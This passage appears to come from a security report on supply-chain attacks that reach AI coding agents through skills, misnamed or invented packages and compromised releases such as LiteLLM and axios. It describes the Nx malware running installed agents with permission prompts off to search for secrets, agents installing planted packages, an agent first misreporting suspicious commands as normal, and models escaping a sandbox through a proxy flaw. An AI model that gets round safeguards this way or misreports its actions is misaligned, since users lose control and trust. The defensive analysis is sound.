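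Automatic scanners don't reliably catch such skills. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the security firm AIR published a harmless fake skill. The skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, according to AIR, reached 26,000 agents. A harmless skill contains less for a scanner to detect than a malicious one, so the test mainly shows how far an untrustworthy skill can spread.

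AIR later found real malware that had passed such checks. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), an attacker had been publishing altered copies of popular coding skills since July. One was still on skills.sh in late November and had passed three security audits. The attacker's original account was gone by then, but AIR counted 487 public repositories that still contained the malware. Most were GitHub forks, and 20 belonged to real developers and had been changed by the attacker with a stolen access token.

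## How agents choose packages, and the risk of wrong names

Skills and servers bring in packages that other people chose, but coding agents also choose packages themselves. An agent can pick an outdated version or get the name wrong. If the name is wrong, the agent may install a stranger's code or request a package that doesn't exist.

### How often agents add packages

Agents seem to add few dependencies when they work on existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests from five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Only 345 (1.3%) added a dependency to a project's specification. The share was 6.1% for C# and 2.8% for Python, but no more than 0.2% for Go and JavaScript. Agents imported outside packages in 21.8% of the pull requests, so they presumably used mostly packages that the projects already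 had.

Singla and colleagues counted 53,277 dependency changes in the same collection of pull requests, and about 24,000 of those changes (45%) added a dependency. Both results can be correct because Twist and Zhang's 1.3% is a share of pull requests, while the 45% is a share of changes. A pull request that creates a new project may add dozens of packages at once. The 345 pull requests in the first study added 2,128 dependencies, about six each.

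This doesn't explain why one study counted 11 times as many additions as the other. If 1.3% of Singla and colleagues' 33,596 pull requests had added dependencies, each of those would have added about 55 on average. Neither paper discusses the gap. Singla and colleagues covered seven ecosystems instead of four languages, and they may have counted a package several times if an agent added it to several specification files. Twist and Zhang may also have missed some additions, since they found new dependencies in only nine of 7,480 JavaScript pull requests, so the true share could be higher than 1.3%.

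Both studies covered only specification files, so they missed any package that an agent installed temporarily. An agent that repairs report-tool might install a PDF viewer to check its work and then delete it. The viewer's code would have run with the agent's authority, but the pull request would contain no trace of it. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent downloaded an old Java development kit just to build a project. Agents that do other kinds of work, such as booking travel, don't submit pull requests.

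How often an agent adds a package also depends on the task. Sharma and colleagues wrote 60 short programming tasks, each based on a popular package that the task didn't name. Claude Code, running the model Opus 5.5, added the package in 146 of 180 runs. This 81% rate isn't typical, because the researchers designed the tasks so that a package would be useful. But it suggests that agents add few packages in pull requests because most of that work doesn't need new ones, not because agents avoid them.

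### Outdated and vulnerable versions

Singla and colleagues found known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of the package versions that agents added or updated to, compared with 1.64% for humans. A fixed version was already available for 87% of the vulnerable versions that agents chose. The agents and humans may have worked on different kinds of tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent would do worse than a person on the same task.

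Agents probably choose outdated versions partly because their models reproduce old version numbers from training data. In Sharma and colleagues' test, Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs in which it added the package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. For npm and PyPI packages, the agents mostly used commands that fetch the newest version, and none of their choices were outdated. GitHub's automation service has no such command, so the agents used version numbers from training data, and every version they chose for it was outdated.

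Agents also accept vulnerable versions that a project already specifies. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked nine combinations of agent program and model to set up such projects. The agents installed the vulnerable version in all 270 runs. Opus 4.8 named the flaw in 43 of its 60 runs, but only after installation.

Always taking the newest version protects against old flaws, but not against a newly poisoned release. Sharma and colleagues' tool, Yul, stops an agent from writing any version specification that excludes the latest release, but the poisoned LiteLLM release was the latest one at the time. METR's one-week wait for new releases has the opposite weakness, because it delays repairs.

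### Typosquatting and dependency confusion

Typosquatting is registering a package name that resembles a legitimate one, such as "tranformers" for "transformers", in the hope that someone will install it by mistake. In 2016, Tschacher measured how often people make such mistakes and, according to Bagmar and Saraf, recorded 45,334 installations of misspelled packages in two weeks across Python, JavaScript and Ruby.

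Large numbers of people still install packages under the wrong name. The Python package scikit-learn is imported as sklearn, so many developers try to install it under that name. A placeholder package called sklearn, which warns users about the mistake, was downloaded 1.77 million times in 30 days in mid-2026.

A wrong name can also spread through other people's projects. Bagmar and Saraf found tdqm, a misspelling of the popular package tqdm, in more than 960 Python dependency files on GitHub. Anyone who installs from one of those files gets tdqm without mistyping anything. An attacker can also add a misleadingly named package to the dependency graph, as happened with a fake cryptography package in the attack on axios.

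Besides misspellings, a 2023 study by Neupane and colleagues covers misleading names that add a word to a real package's name or borrow a well-known brand.

In dependency confusion, an installer fetches a package with the right name from the wrong registry. Suppose a company keeps a package called billing-core, version 1.4, in a private registry. An attacker publishes a different package called billing-core on PyPI and gives it version 99.0. If pip is set up to check both registries, it installs the attacker's package because the version number is higher.

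In 2021, the security researcher Birsan disclosed attacks of this kind that had reached Apple, Microsoft and other companies. In a similar attack on the machine-learning framework PyTorch, attackers later published a malicious package on PyPI with the same name as one of PyTorch's dependencies, torchtriton. The malicious package stole keys from people who had followed the normal installation instructions. Those people had asked only for PyTorch, so a review of the packages they named would not have included torchtriton.

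### Finding malicious packages without too many false alarms

A registry could scan every new package for signs of an attack, but even a low error rate creates a lot of work. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a scanner on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, or about 2,500 a day. Each day, the scanner found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms. It wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of packages, but nearly half of its alerts were false. If it had wrongly flagged 1%, staff would have had to check about 25 harmless packages a day to find the same malicious ones.

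The scanner looks for malicious packages in general, including those with ordinary names. *ConfuGuard* (2025) and *AgentGuard* (2026) focus on misleading names. They also use package metadata, which can help distinguish a harmless package with a similar name from an imitation.

Registry operators have cited high false-alarm rates as a major obstacle to automatic scanning, according to *CHASE* (2026). Without reliable scanning, a malicious package may remain available for years. One that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service was on PyPI from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times. In March 2024, PyPI had to temporarily stop accepting new packages because attackers were uploading so many typosquatting packages.

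### How agents respond to a wrong name

Bagmar and Saraf also tested whether agents notice wrong names and untrusted sources. They planted these in the documentation or dependency files of small Python projects, then asked each agent to set up the project and install its dependencies, without mentioning security.

The agents installed the wrong package in 91 (8.4%) of the 1,080 runs with a planted name. In 68 of those 91 runs, the agent pointed out the problem after installing the package, when malicious code might already have run.

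| Agent program and model | Wrong name installed (of 120 runs) | Dependency confusion missed (of 10 runs) | Hidden registry missed (of 10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 24 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 1 | 9 | 4 |
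| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 46 | 8 | 10 |

Most of the mistakes involved plausible names. Agents almost always corrected obvious misspellings, but they accepted plausible names, such as azurecore for azure-core, in 53 of 270 runs. Cursor did so in 28 of its 30 runs. Agents made another 36 mistakes when the documentation gave a persuasive reason to use a misspelled name.

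Agents were worse at noticing an untrusted source. In the cases shown in the table's last column, a line in the dependency file directed pip to a second registry that the attacker controlled. Many companies use the same kind of line to reach their private registries, which may be why most agents treated it as normal.

The results also depended on the agent program. When the README directed the agent to an untrusted registry on the same machine, Opus 4.8 noticed this in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. When the registry was on an outside website, Sonnet 4.6 noticed it in all 10 runs in Copilot CLI but in none in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first difference to Claude Code's checkpoint before commands, and the second to security instructions that Copilot CLI gives the model. An evaluator who tests a model in one agent program therefore can't assume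 that it will choose packages as carefully in another.

The 8.4% figure is how often these agents installed a wrong package name that someone had already placed in the project. Every run contained such an attack, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary installations go wrong. The test also doesn't show how often agents come up with wrong names themselves.

### Names that models invent

Language models sometimes write code that requires a package nobody has published. If an attacker registers the invented name, anyone who follows the model's suggestion installs the attacker's code. Registering a name for this purpose is called slopsquatting.

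The usual baseline is a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, which collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different nonexistent package names. Most of these names came from one model, so an attacker who registered one of those would have reached only that model's users.

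In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same programming questions to five newer models. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, corrects the earlier ones and covers 199,840 answers with Python or JavaScript code. Churilov extracted the package names from installation commands and import lines, then checked them against the live registries twice, at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented only if no such package existed when the model produced it.

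Churilov also excluded correct import lines in which the imported name differs from the package name. For example, a program that uses the package opencv-python contains the line "import cv2". A simple check for a package called cv2 could wrongly count that line as an error.

| Model | Invented share of Python mentions | Invented share of JavaScript mentions | Invented share of all mentions | Answers with an invented name |
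|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented mentions but the lowest share of affected answers. It gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and those answers can't contain a package name.

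The best result in 2024 was 3.59%, so the newer commercial models show little improvement. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, did much better than the 2024 open-source average. But the two studies aren't exactly comparable. Churilov's corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, and similar corrections might have lowered the 2024 figures. The questions had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training and made fewer mistakes.

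All five models invented 104 of the same names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are especially useful to an attacker because one registration could reach users of several companies' models. Of these names, 54 differ by a single character from the name of a real package, so slopsquatting can't always be distinguished from typosquatting. Some of the 104 are safe. For example, four of the npm names begin with a prefix that belongs to an organization, so nobody else can register them.

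### How often someone registers an invented name

Within roughly six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the models invented, or about 1%. At least one of these packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep the names away from attackers.

Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident in April 2026, which allowed a test of whether publishing names encourages people to register them. People registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each group. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, because in the main comparison the study could have detected only an increase from about 1% to about 10% or more.

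The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. npm has replaced 13 of these packages with harmless placeholders, so an attacker presumably can't take those names again. The other 10 are PyPI packages that no longer exist. A model can keep recommending a malicious package after its removal because the training data may still contain the name.

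These measurements provide little evidence about the newest models, since the five models tested date from October 2025 to March 2026. They also cover only part of what an agent does, because each model answered a question once, without looking anything up, and nobody ran the code.

### Agents that can check the registry

When an agent invents a package name, it usually finds out quickly because the installation fails. It can then search the registry and choose a real package. But if an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds, and no error message warns the agent that it has installed the attacker's package.

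*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested a system that checks package names before accepting an answer. It looks up each package on PyPI. If the package exists, a second program judges whether it looks suspicious, mainly from the number of maintainers and whether it links to GitHub. The system gives a model two attempts at a task, then passes it to a larger model.

The first model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small enough to run on many personal computers. It passed the check on the first attempt for 186 of 300 prompts. A second attempt brought the total to 214, and the larger model raised it to 228, or 76%. The researchers had designed 105 of the prompts to provoke mistakes, and the first model rarely failed on routine tasks. The retries also included no explanation of the error, so an agent that receives error messages might recover more often.

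About half of the 179 warnings were for packages that existed on PyPI, so Raj and Sahu conclude that checking whether a name exists would have missed half of the problem. That is probably an overestimate, because 36 of those warnings were for the name pil, and "import PIL" is correct in a program that uses the package Pillow. Churilov's method would have excluded that import. A missing link to GitHub also doesn't prove that a package is malicious.

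TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor with a live package check invent fewer packages, but that such checks don't eliminate the problem. In a small demonstration of how it can persist, Sharma and colleagues asked Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. The agent tried, but Yul blocked the change because the name wasn't in the registry. Their main experiment measured outdated versions, so it doesn't give a rate of invented names for these newer models.

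*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prevents a model from writing unregistered package names. A model writes a name in short pieces, choosing each piece from many possibilities. When the model is writing an installation command, PackMonitor removes every piece that can't lead to a name on an approved list. This reduced the rate of invented packages to zero for five models and added at most 0.3 seconds to each answer.

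The method guarantees that a package is on the list, but not that it's the right one. If the list is a current copy of the registry, it includes every typosquatting package that nobody has removed. An older copy would omit names that attackers registered recently, but also new legitimate packages. The method also requires control over how the model chooses each piece of text, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

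### An invented name that spread through skills

A package name that one model invents can reach other agents if someone saves it in a skill. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the spread of one such name, react-codeshift, which didn't belong to any existing package. The name looks like a mixture of two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod. It first appeared on GitHub in October 2025, when a developer added 47 machine-written skills to a public collection. At least two of those skills contained a command to download and run react-codeshift with npx.

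Other developers copied the collection, and the name spread to 237 repositories, including a Japanese translation. In January 2026, Eriksen registered react-codeshift on npm as an empty package so that attackers couldn't take the name. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, probably from automated scanners and copies of the registry, then one to four a day for the next five days. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills, although a person running the same command would produce the same data.

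## Compromised packages that reached AI agents

Checking a package's name doesn't protect against a malicious release of the real package. In 2026, attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM, axios, MemOS and Microsoft's agent-framework, all of which are used to build agents or their tools. According to PyPI, most malware on its index arrives as a new package that someone has to be tricked into installing. A malicious release of an established package reaches existing users as an ordinary update.

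The evidence that agents ran the malicious code varies. A victim of the LiteLLM attack, whose editor started an MCP server, gave a detailed account. The MemOS plugin runs inside an agent program by design. Axios and agent-framework are common in agent software, but the reports on those attacks don't identify an affected agent.

### LiteLLM: an old server that still started

LiteLLM lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. Its release process ran Trivy, a software security scanner that attackers had compromised earlier in March 2026. According to PyPI, this exposed a key for publishing packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers apparently bypassed the project's release process and uploaded two releases directly to PyPI on March 24. The project's public code repository contained no malicious code, so reviewing only the repository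 would not have revealed the attack.

Trivy was part of the process that produced LiteLLM's releases. LiteLLM's users did not install it, and a dependency graph of LiteLLM would not have included it.

The engineer at FutureSearch described the MCP server that fetched the bad release as "mostly deprecated". Cursor started the server anyway because it was still in the editor's configuration, and the server's specification set no version for LiteLLM.

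In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy, a component for running a shared gateway to language models, so developers who used the release only to call a model were unaffected. Version 1.82.8 had the same kind of code in the proxy but also included a startup file that ran whenever Python started, so any later Python program could set off the malware.

The malware had the same permissions as whoever ran Python. It collected passwords, cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give access to other computers) and cryptocurrency wallets, then sent them to a server with a name resembling LiteLLM's. FutureSearch found that on machines in a Kubernetes cluster, it also tried to read the whole cluster's secrets and install itself on every computer there. A tool server on one laptop could have given an attacker access to a company's production systems if the laptop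 held the necessary credentials.

A programming mistake in the malware exposed the attack. The startup file launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on. The engineer's Mac, which had 48 GB of memory, froze with about 11,000 processes running. Cursor had asked for network access at about the same moment, but the engineer noticed the malware only because of the freeze.

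After restarting, the engineer asked Claude Code to investigate. It first insisted that the suspicious commands were how it normally ran shell commands. After further questioning, it found the package in uvx's download cache and reproduced the attack in a container two minutes later. FutureSearch reports that the damage to the company was minimal and that no user data leaked.

Hundreds of automated accounts flooded the GitHub page where users were discussing the attack, and someone with control of the owner's account closed the page. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* cites an analysis that found a 76% overlap between these accounts and those that had earlier disrupted reports about Trivy.

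### 46 minutes or two and a half hours

FutureSearch and PyPI published different figures for the LiteLLM attack. The day after the attack, FutureSearch wrote that PyPI had quarantined both releases at 11:25 UTC, 46 minutes after the first appeared at 10:39. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in that time. PyPI later reported an exposure window of 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

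PyPI's figures are better for the whole attack because PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. They also rule out the earlier time of 11:25, since PyPI had not yet received a report of the malware by then. The first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to act. LiteLLM's maintainers also gave a window of about 40 minutes, but they wrote before PyPI published its report, and they advised anyone who had installed the package as late as 16:00 UTC to check their machine.

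The two download counts are compatible because they cover different time windows. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes in PyPI's public download logs, or about 1,020 a minute. PyPI's total covers 152 minutes, at about 780 a minute. FutureSearch's figure is therefore probably a partial count, covering roughly the first 40% of PyPI's total.

Both numbers include repeated and automated downloads, so neither is a count of victims. Of the 46,996 downloads, 14,532 were of version 1.82.7, whose malicious code ran only if a program imported the proxy.

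FutureSearch counts all 23,142 downloads of version 1.82.8 by the installer pip as environments where the malware ran during installation. That count is probably too high. Python reads startup files when it starts, and pip is already running when it adds a new one, so the malware normally wouldn't run until the next Python process started. On most machines that would happen soon, but a machine that only downloaded the package, or that was deleted right after the installation, may never have run the malware.

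### Which projects would have accepted the bad releases

FutureSearch also examined the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM. At the time of the attack, 2,054 of them (88%) had specifications that allowed a malicious version.

| What the package's specification required | Packages | Allowed a malicious version |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| A range that included the malicious versions | 383 | Yes |
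| No particular version | 283 | Yes |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |
| A range that ended before the malicious versions | 74 | No |

Most of these packages set only a minimum version for the dependency. This excludes earlier releases with missing features or known flaws, but it doesn't block a bad release published later.

The 88% is the share of packages that would have accepted a malicious version. Packages actually received one only when someone installed them during the attack without a lockfile that recorded an earlier LiteLLM version. The download figures fit this. Downloads of safe versions came disproportionately from uv, whose users often have lockfiles, while pip accounted for 71% of the downloads of version 1.82.8.

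A maintainer's lockfile doesn't protect people who install the maintainer's package. Suppose report-tool, the earlier example, depended on LiteLLM and its developer's lockfile specified a safe version. The developer's tests would have run safely all morning, but a new user who installed report-tool from PyPI could have received the malware. FutureSearch's count of 2,054 exposed packages left out those that depend on LiteLLM through another package, so the actual number was higher. The count also excluded anything not on PyPI, such as private projects and most finished applications.

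The risk to LiteLLM users that morning depended on how they installed it. People who ran the official container image were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies.

### Axios: one new line in the specification

On March 31, 2026, a week after the LiteLLM attack, an attacker took over an axios maintainer's npm account and published two malicious releases of the package. Many MCP servers and agent skills use axios to make web requests.

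Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compared the first compromised version, 1.14.1, with the release before it. The source code was identical, and the only meaningful change was a new dependency in the package specification. Nothing in axios used this dependency, plain-crypto-js, whose name resembles that of the real package crypto-js.

When npm installed axios, it also installed the new dependency, plain-crypto-js, and automatically ran its installation script, which downloaded remote-access malware for the victim's operating system. For an MCP server that listed axios as a dependency, the malicious code was two steps down the dependency graph, in a package that had not existed two days earlier.

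The attacker had prepared this in advance. Another account published a first version of plain-crypto-js, which was probably a harmless copy of crypto-js, about 18 hours before the malicious one. The malicious version followed at 23:59 UTC on March 30, and axios 1.14.1 came out 22 minutes later. At 01:00, the attacker released 0.30.4, a version in the older axios series. StepSecurity reported that it contained the same backdoor, so projects still using that series could receive the malware too.

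The remote-access program ran with the permissions of whoever had installed axios. It sent the attacker a list of files in the user's main folders and could then receive commands. Two of its three versions had serious bugs. The Windows version set itself to run at each login but never contacted the attacker for instructions. The Linux version sent the list of files, then crashed if it was running in a container or an automated build.

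Many agents run in Linux containers, so those bugs probably limited the harm to agents. An attacker whose code didn't have those bugs would have gained full remote control in the same three hours.

The installation script also deleted itself and replaced the package's specification with a clean copy. Someone who opened the folder afterwards would have found no sign that a script had run, though the package itself was still there under its unfamiliar name.

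Datadog identified two warning signs in npm's public records. The project normally published this series through an automated process on GitHub, but version 1.14.1 came directly from the maintainer's account, and the email address on that account had changed. A program that compared each release's publisher with the previous release's could have flagged the change immediately.

People found the attack quickly but had trouble stopping it. At 01:38, 77 minutes after the first compromised release appeared, another axios maintainer proposed a way to mark the releases as unsafe, but the hijacked account had higher permissions and could undo any fix. Ashish Kurmi of the security firm StepSecurity reported the attack on the project's GitHub page at 02:19 and again at 02:32. The attacker deleted both reports, but a third, posted at 03:00, stayed up.

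The other maintainer then persuaded npm to act, and at 03:25 it replaced plain-crypto-js with a harmless placeholder. This ended the attack, although the two axios releases stayed available for about 15 more minutes. The owner of the hijacked account had two-factor authentication enabled and suspected that the attacker had used a recovery code.

### MemOS: malware that ran when an agent remembered something

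*MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) describes MemOS as an open-source framework that gives language models and agents a memory. One of its npm packages is a plugin for the agent program OpenClaw. Before the agent processes a prompt, the plugin searches a memory service for relevant information, and after a run it stores new memories.

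On September 23, 2026, attackers published three malicious versions of this plugin and one of MemoryOS, the framework's Python package. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that the security firm SafeDep found the attackers had added commits to MemTensor's GitHub repositories that made the company's release process leak its publishing keys. How they gained permission to add commits was still unconfirmed five days later, according to Antipov's *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (2026).

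The plugin's malware ran when OpenClaw's gateway started and again each time the agent recalled a memory. The Python version ran when a program imported the framework. Neither ran during installation, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped them. A tester who installed either package and examined the machine without starting anything would have seen no suspicious activity.

The malware received the agent process's environment variables. During a memory recall, it also received the text of the user's prompt, which a memory plugin normally needs to search for relevant memories. The malware then looked for credentials to code repositories, cloud services and package registries.

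This case adds the user's prompts to the files, keys and network connections that reviewers usually consider. A reviewer who checked only whether the plugin could read files would have missed that it could also pass on the user's prompts.

Versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 were malicious, while 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean. According to 林 (2026), in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*, the malicious versions all appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC, which suggests that the attackers were refining their malware between attempts. Within a few hours, the same installation command could install a clean plugin, then a malicious one, then a clean one again.

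Security firms found the attack on the day it happened. PyPI had quarantined MemoryOS by the time The Hacker News published its article, but the malicious npm versions were still available. Antipov reports that they were gone by September 28, so they were available for between several hours and five days.

The malware could also spread by using stolen keys to publish infected versions of other packages. The security firm Aikido looked for public repositories where this had happened and found none, so the confirmed damage was limited to the two MemTensor packages.

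### agent-framework: a stealer at every Python start

Microsoft's agent-framework is a metapackage, meaning that it contains little code and mainly installs the other packages in the company's toolkit for building agents. Attackers published version 1.26.1 on PyPI at 20:35 UTC on November 17, 2026, and version 1.26.2 at 21:08. Neither was available by 21:30, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026).

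Both releases added a startup file, as in the LiteLLM attack, so the malware ran whenever Python started. Unlike the LiteLLM malware, it marked the processes it started so that they wouldn't start it again and freeze the computer, which might have alerted an engineer. It also ran in the background without delaying the user's program.

SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) reports that SafeDep's automatic scanner flagged version 1.26.1 after 22 minutes and version 1.26.2 after four. PyPI had stopped offering the first release by the time the second appeared, but the attackers could still publish, so they uploaded the stealer again under different file names.

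The malware copied environment variables and credential files, and it also requested new credentials. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, lets a program on an authorized machine request a temporary access token, and GitHub's automation service has a similar feature. The malware requested tokens from Azure, and its second version also requested them from GitHub. This is a direct form of ambient authority, because the services issued tokens to any code running on an authorized machine. The attackers could therefore have gained access even through a machine with no stored keys.

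Nobody has established how the attackers got in. SafeDep found that an account created on the day of the attack had permission to publish agent-framework and five related packages. The account probably uploaded the malicious releases, but neither PyPI nor Microsoft had published the records that would confirm this.

The account still had those permissions the next day, which left a risk even for users who followed the usual advice and pinned a clean version of agent-framework, such as 1.26.0. A fresh resolution of 1.26.0 also installs four of the five related packages and accepts any release of them below version 2.0. If the attacker had published a malicious release of one of those four within that range, a fresh install of the pinned version would have included it. None of the five had a new release between November 12 and SafeDep's report on November 18.

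Users also had no reliable way to recognize a genuine release. PyPI can store a signed statement of where a release came from, but the genuine version 1.26.0 lacked one too, so users could not identify the malicious releases by its absence. A minor clue was that the malicious releases had only a pre-built package, while earlier releases since 1.20.0 also included a source archive.

The number of times the malicious versions were downloaded is unknown. Read gives about 41,000 downloads in an ordinary week, or roughly four a minute. If traffic that evening was typical, there were about 220 downloads of all versions in the 55 minutes between the first malicious upload and 21:30. LiteLLM, by comparison, gets about 1,700 downloads a minute.

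### Comparing the exposure windows

The attacks lasted between minutes and days, and the time that defenders needed to notice them varied almost as much.

| Malicious release | From publication to first known alert | From publication to removal |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| axios 1.14.1 | 1 hour 17 minutes | About 3 hours |
| MemOS plugin for OpenClaw | Less than 7 hours | Between several hours and 5 days |
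| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 22 minutes | At most 33 minutes |
| agent-framework 1.26.2 | 4 minutes | At most 22 minutes |

The alerts differ in kind. LiteLLM's is the first report to PyPI, axios's is the maintainer's proposed fix, and agent-framework's are automatic detections. For MemOS, the limit comes from Zanki's article, published at 09:16 UTC, though the security firms presumably knew earlier.

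Four attacks are too few to show that registries are getting faster at removing compromised packages, and the September attack on npm lasted longer than the one in March. The telnyx package, which the same group attacked a few days after LiteLLM, stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, even though trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine.

A short attack can do a lot of harm if the package is popular. The LiteLLM attack was shorter than the telnyx attack, but it led to more than 119,000 downloads because so many automated systems fetch the newest version of LiteLLM every minute.

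When an exposure window closes, new downloads of the bad release stop, but it stays on machines that have already installed it. Stolen credentials also continue to work until their owners replace them, and attackers can use them to publish another malicious package. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as it yields more credentials. The LiteLLM attack, which began with Trivy, was part of this cycle.

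### Packages that installed or used an AI agent

Other malicious packages install an agent on the victim's machine or instruct one that is already there. In February 2026, an attacker used a stolen npm publishing key to release an update to the command-line version of Cline, a coding agent. CSO Online's *Compromised npm package silently installs OpenClaw on developer machines* (2026) reports that the update's installation script installed the agent OpenClaw without asking the user.

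OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so a scanner for known malware might not flag it. But it has broad access to the computer and can connect to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack. Someone who had reviewed Cline's tools would have had no reason to consider a second agent with its own tools.

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects, on npm. An installation script looked for command-line AI agents that people had already installed, such as Claude Code and Gemini. It ran them with their permission prompts switched off and instructed them to search the computer for files that might contain secrets. The malware then uploaded what it collected to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

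The agents gave the Nx attackers little additional authority, because the installation script could already read the user's files. But they let the attackers run a flexible search by describing it in ordinary language. The permission prompts gave no protection, because the malware started the agents itself.

*Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports findings from July 2026 by the security firm ESET. The findings concern agent skills, although the headline refers to malicious agents. ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. In the first half of 2026, the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious from about 10,000 to more than 25,000. One set of tools offered legitimate security testing but could also steal credentials and keep privileged access to the machine.

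About 0.3% of the skills were therefore malicious by ESET's standard. Jia and colleagues found that only 194 of 1.4 million skills, or about 0.01%, had been publicly reported as malicious. ESET presumably counted everything its products block, while Jia and colleagues counted only skills that someone had named in public. The rise during the year may partly reflect better detection and a growing number of skills. The figures cover skills that were themselves malicious, unlike the cloned skills that TechRadar reported, which became malicious only later.

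### What the agents did in these attacks

In every package attack, a person outside the agent's organization wrote the malicious code and chose what it would steal. The MemOS attack came closest to involving a model, since an agent's memory recall triggered the malware, but the plugin ran that recall routinely before the agent processed a prompt. None of the reports describes a model that searched for a more powerful package, requested more access or had information about the malicious code.

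In the Nx attack, agents searched for secrets because the attackers' written instructions told them to. In the Cline attack, a script installed OpenClaw. Neither attack is evidence that an agent tried to extend its own capabilities. Tests at OpenAI in which models reached the internet through a flaw in a registry proxy are more relevant to that question, but they involved no malicious package.

These attacks therefore provide little evidence about how a model would behave if it were trying to gain more access, but they caused real harm that testing the model's behavior alone would have missed.

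A bug exposed the malware in LiteLLM, and Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, pointed out that without the bug the attack would have gone undetected for much longer. Eight months later, a scanner found the agent-framework malware, which had no such bug. It is not known how many malicious releases that were harder to notice have reached agents through unscanned packages.

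## Estimating how often an agent inherits an unreviewed capability

No published study appears to measure directly how often an agent inherits an unreviewed capability. Researchers would have to follow real agents over time, record every package and service they used, and compare what each package or service could do with what reviewers had considered. Existing measurements cover only parts of this, but they allow three rough estimates, which concern ordinary updates that add a capability, malicious releases that an agent installs, and invented package names that a stranger has registered.

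### The closest measurements

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared successive releases of 39 MCP servers from January 2025 to September 2026 by installing each release and requesting its list of tools. Across 565 pairs of successive releases, the servers added 907 tools.

Existing tools changed too. For example, the Desktop Commander server's tool for running commands gained an input that lets the agent choose the shell, so a rule a user wrote to limit commands in one shell may not work in another. An automatic labeller flagged 84 changes that gave an agent new control of this kind, such as over where data goes or how code runs. These flagged changes occurred in 20 of the 228 release pairs from third-party servers (about 9%) and in none of the 337 pairs from official servers. Checking by hand, the researchers confirmed 66 of the 84 and found 10 that the labeller had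 missed.

The third-party servers were the 15 most downloaded on npm that met the study's conditions, so the 9% isn't a rate for MCP servers in general. The method detects only changes in a tool's declared inputs, so it misses changes in the packages the tool depends on.

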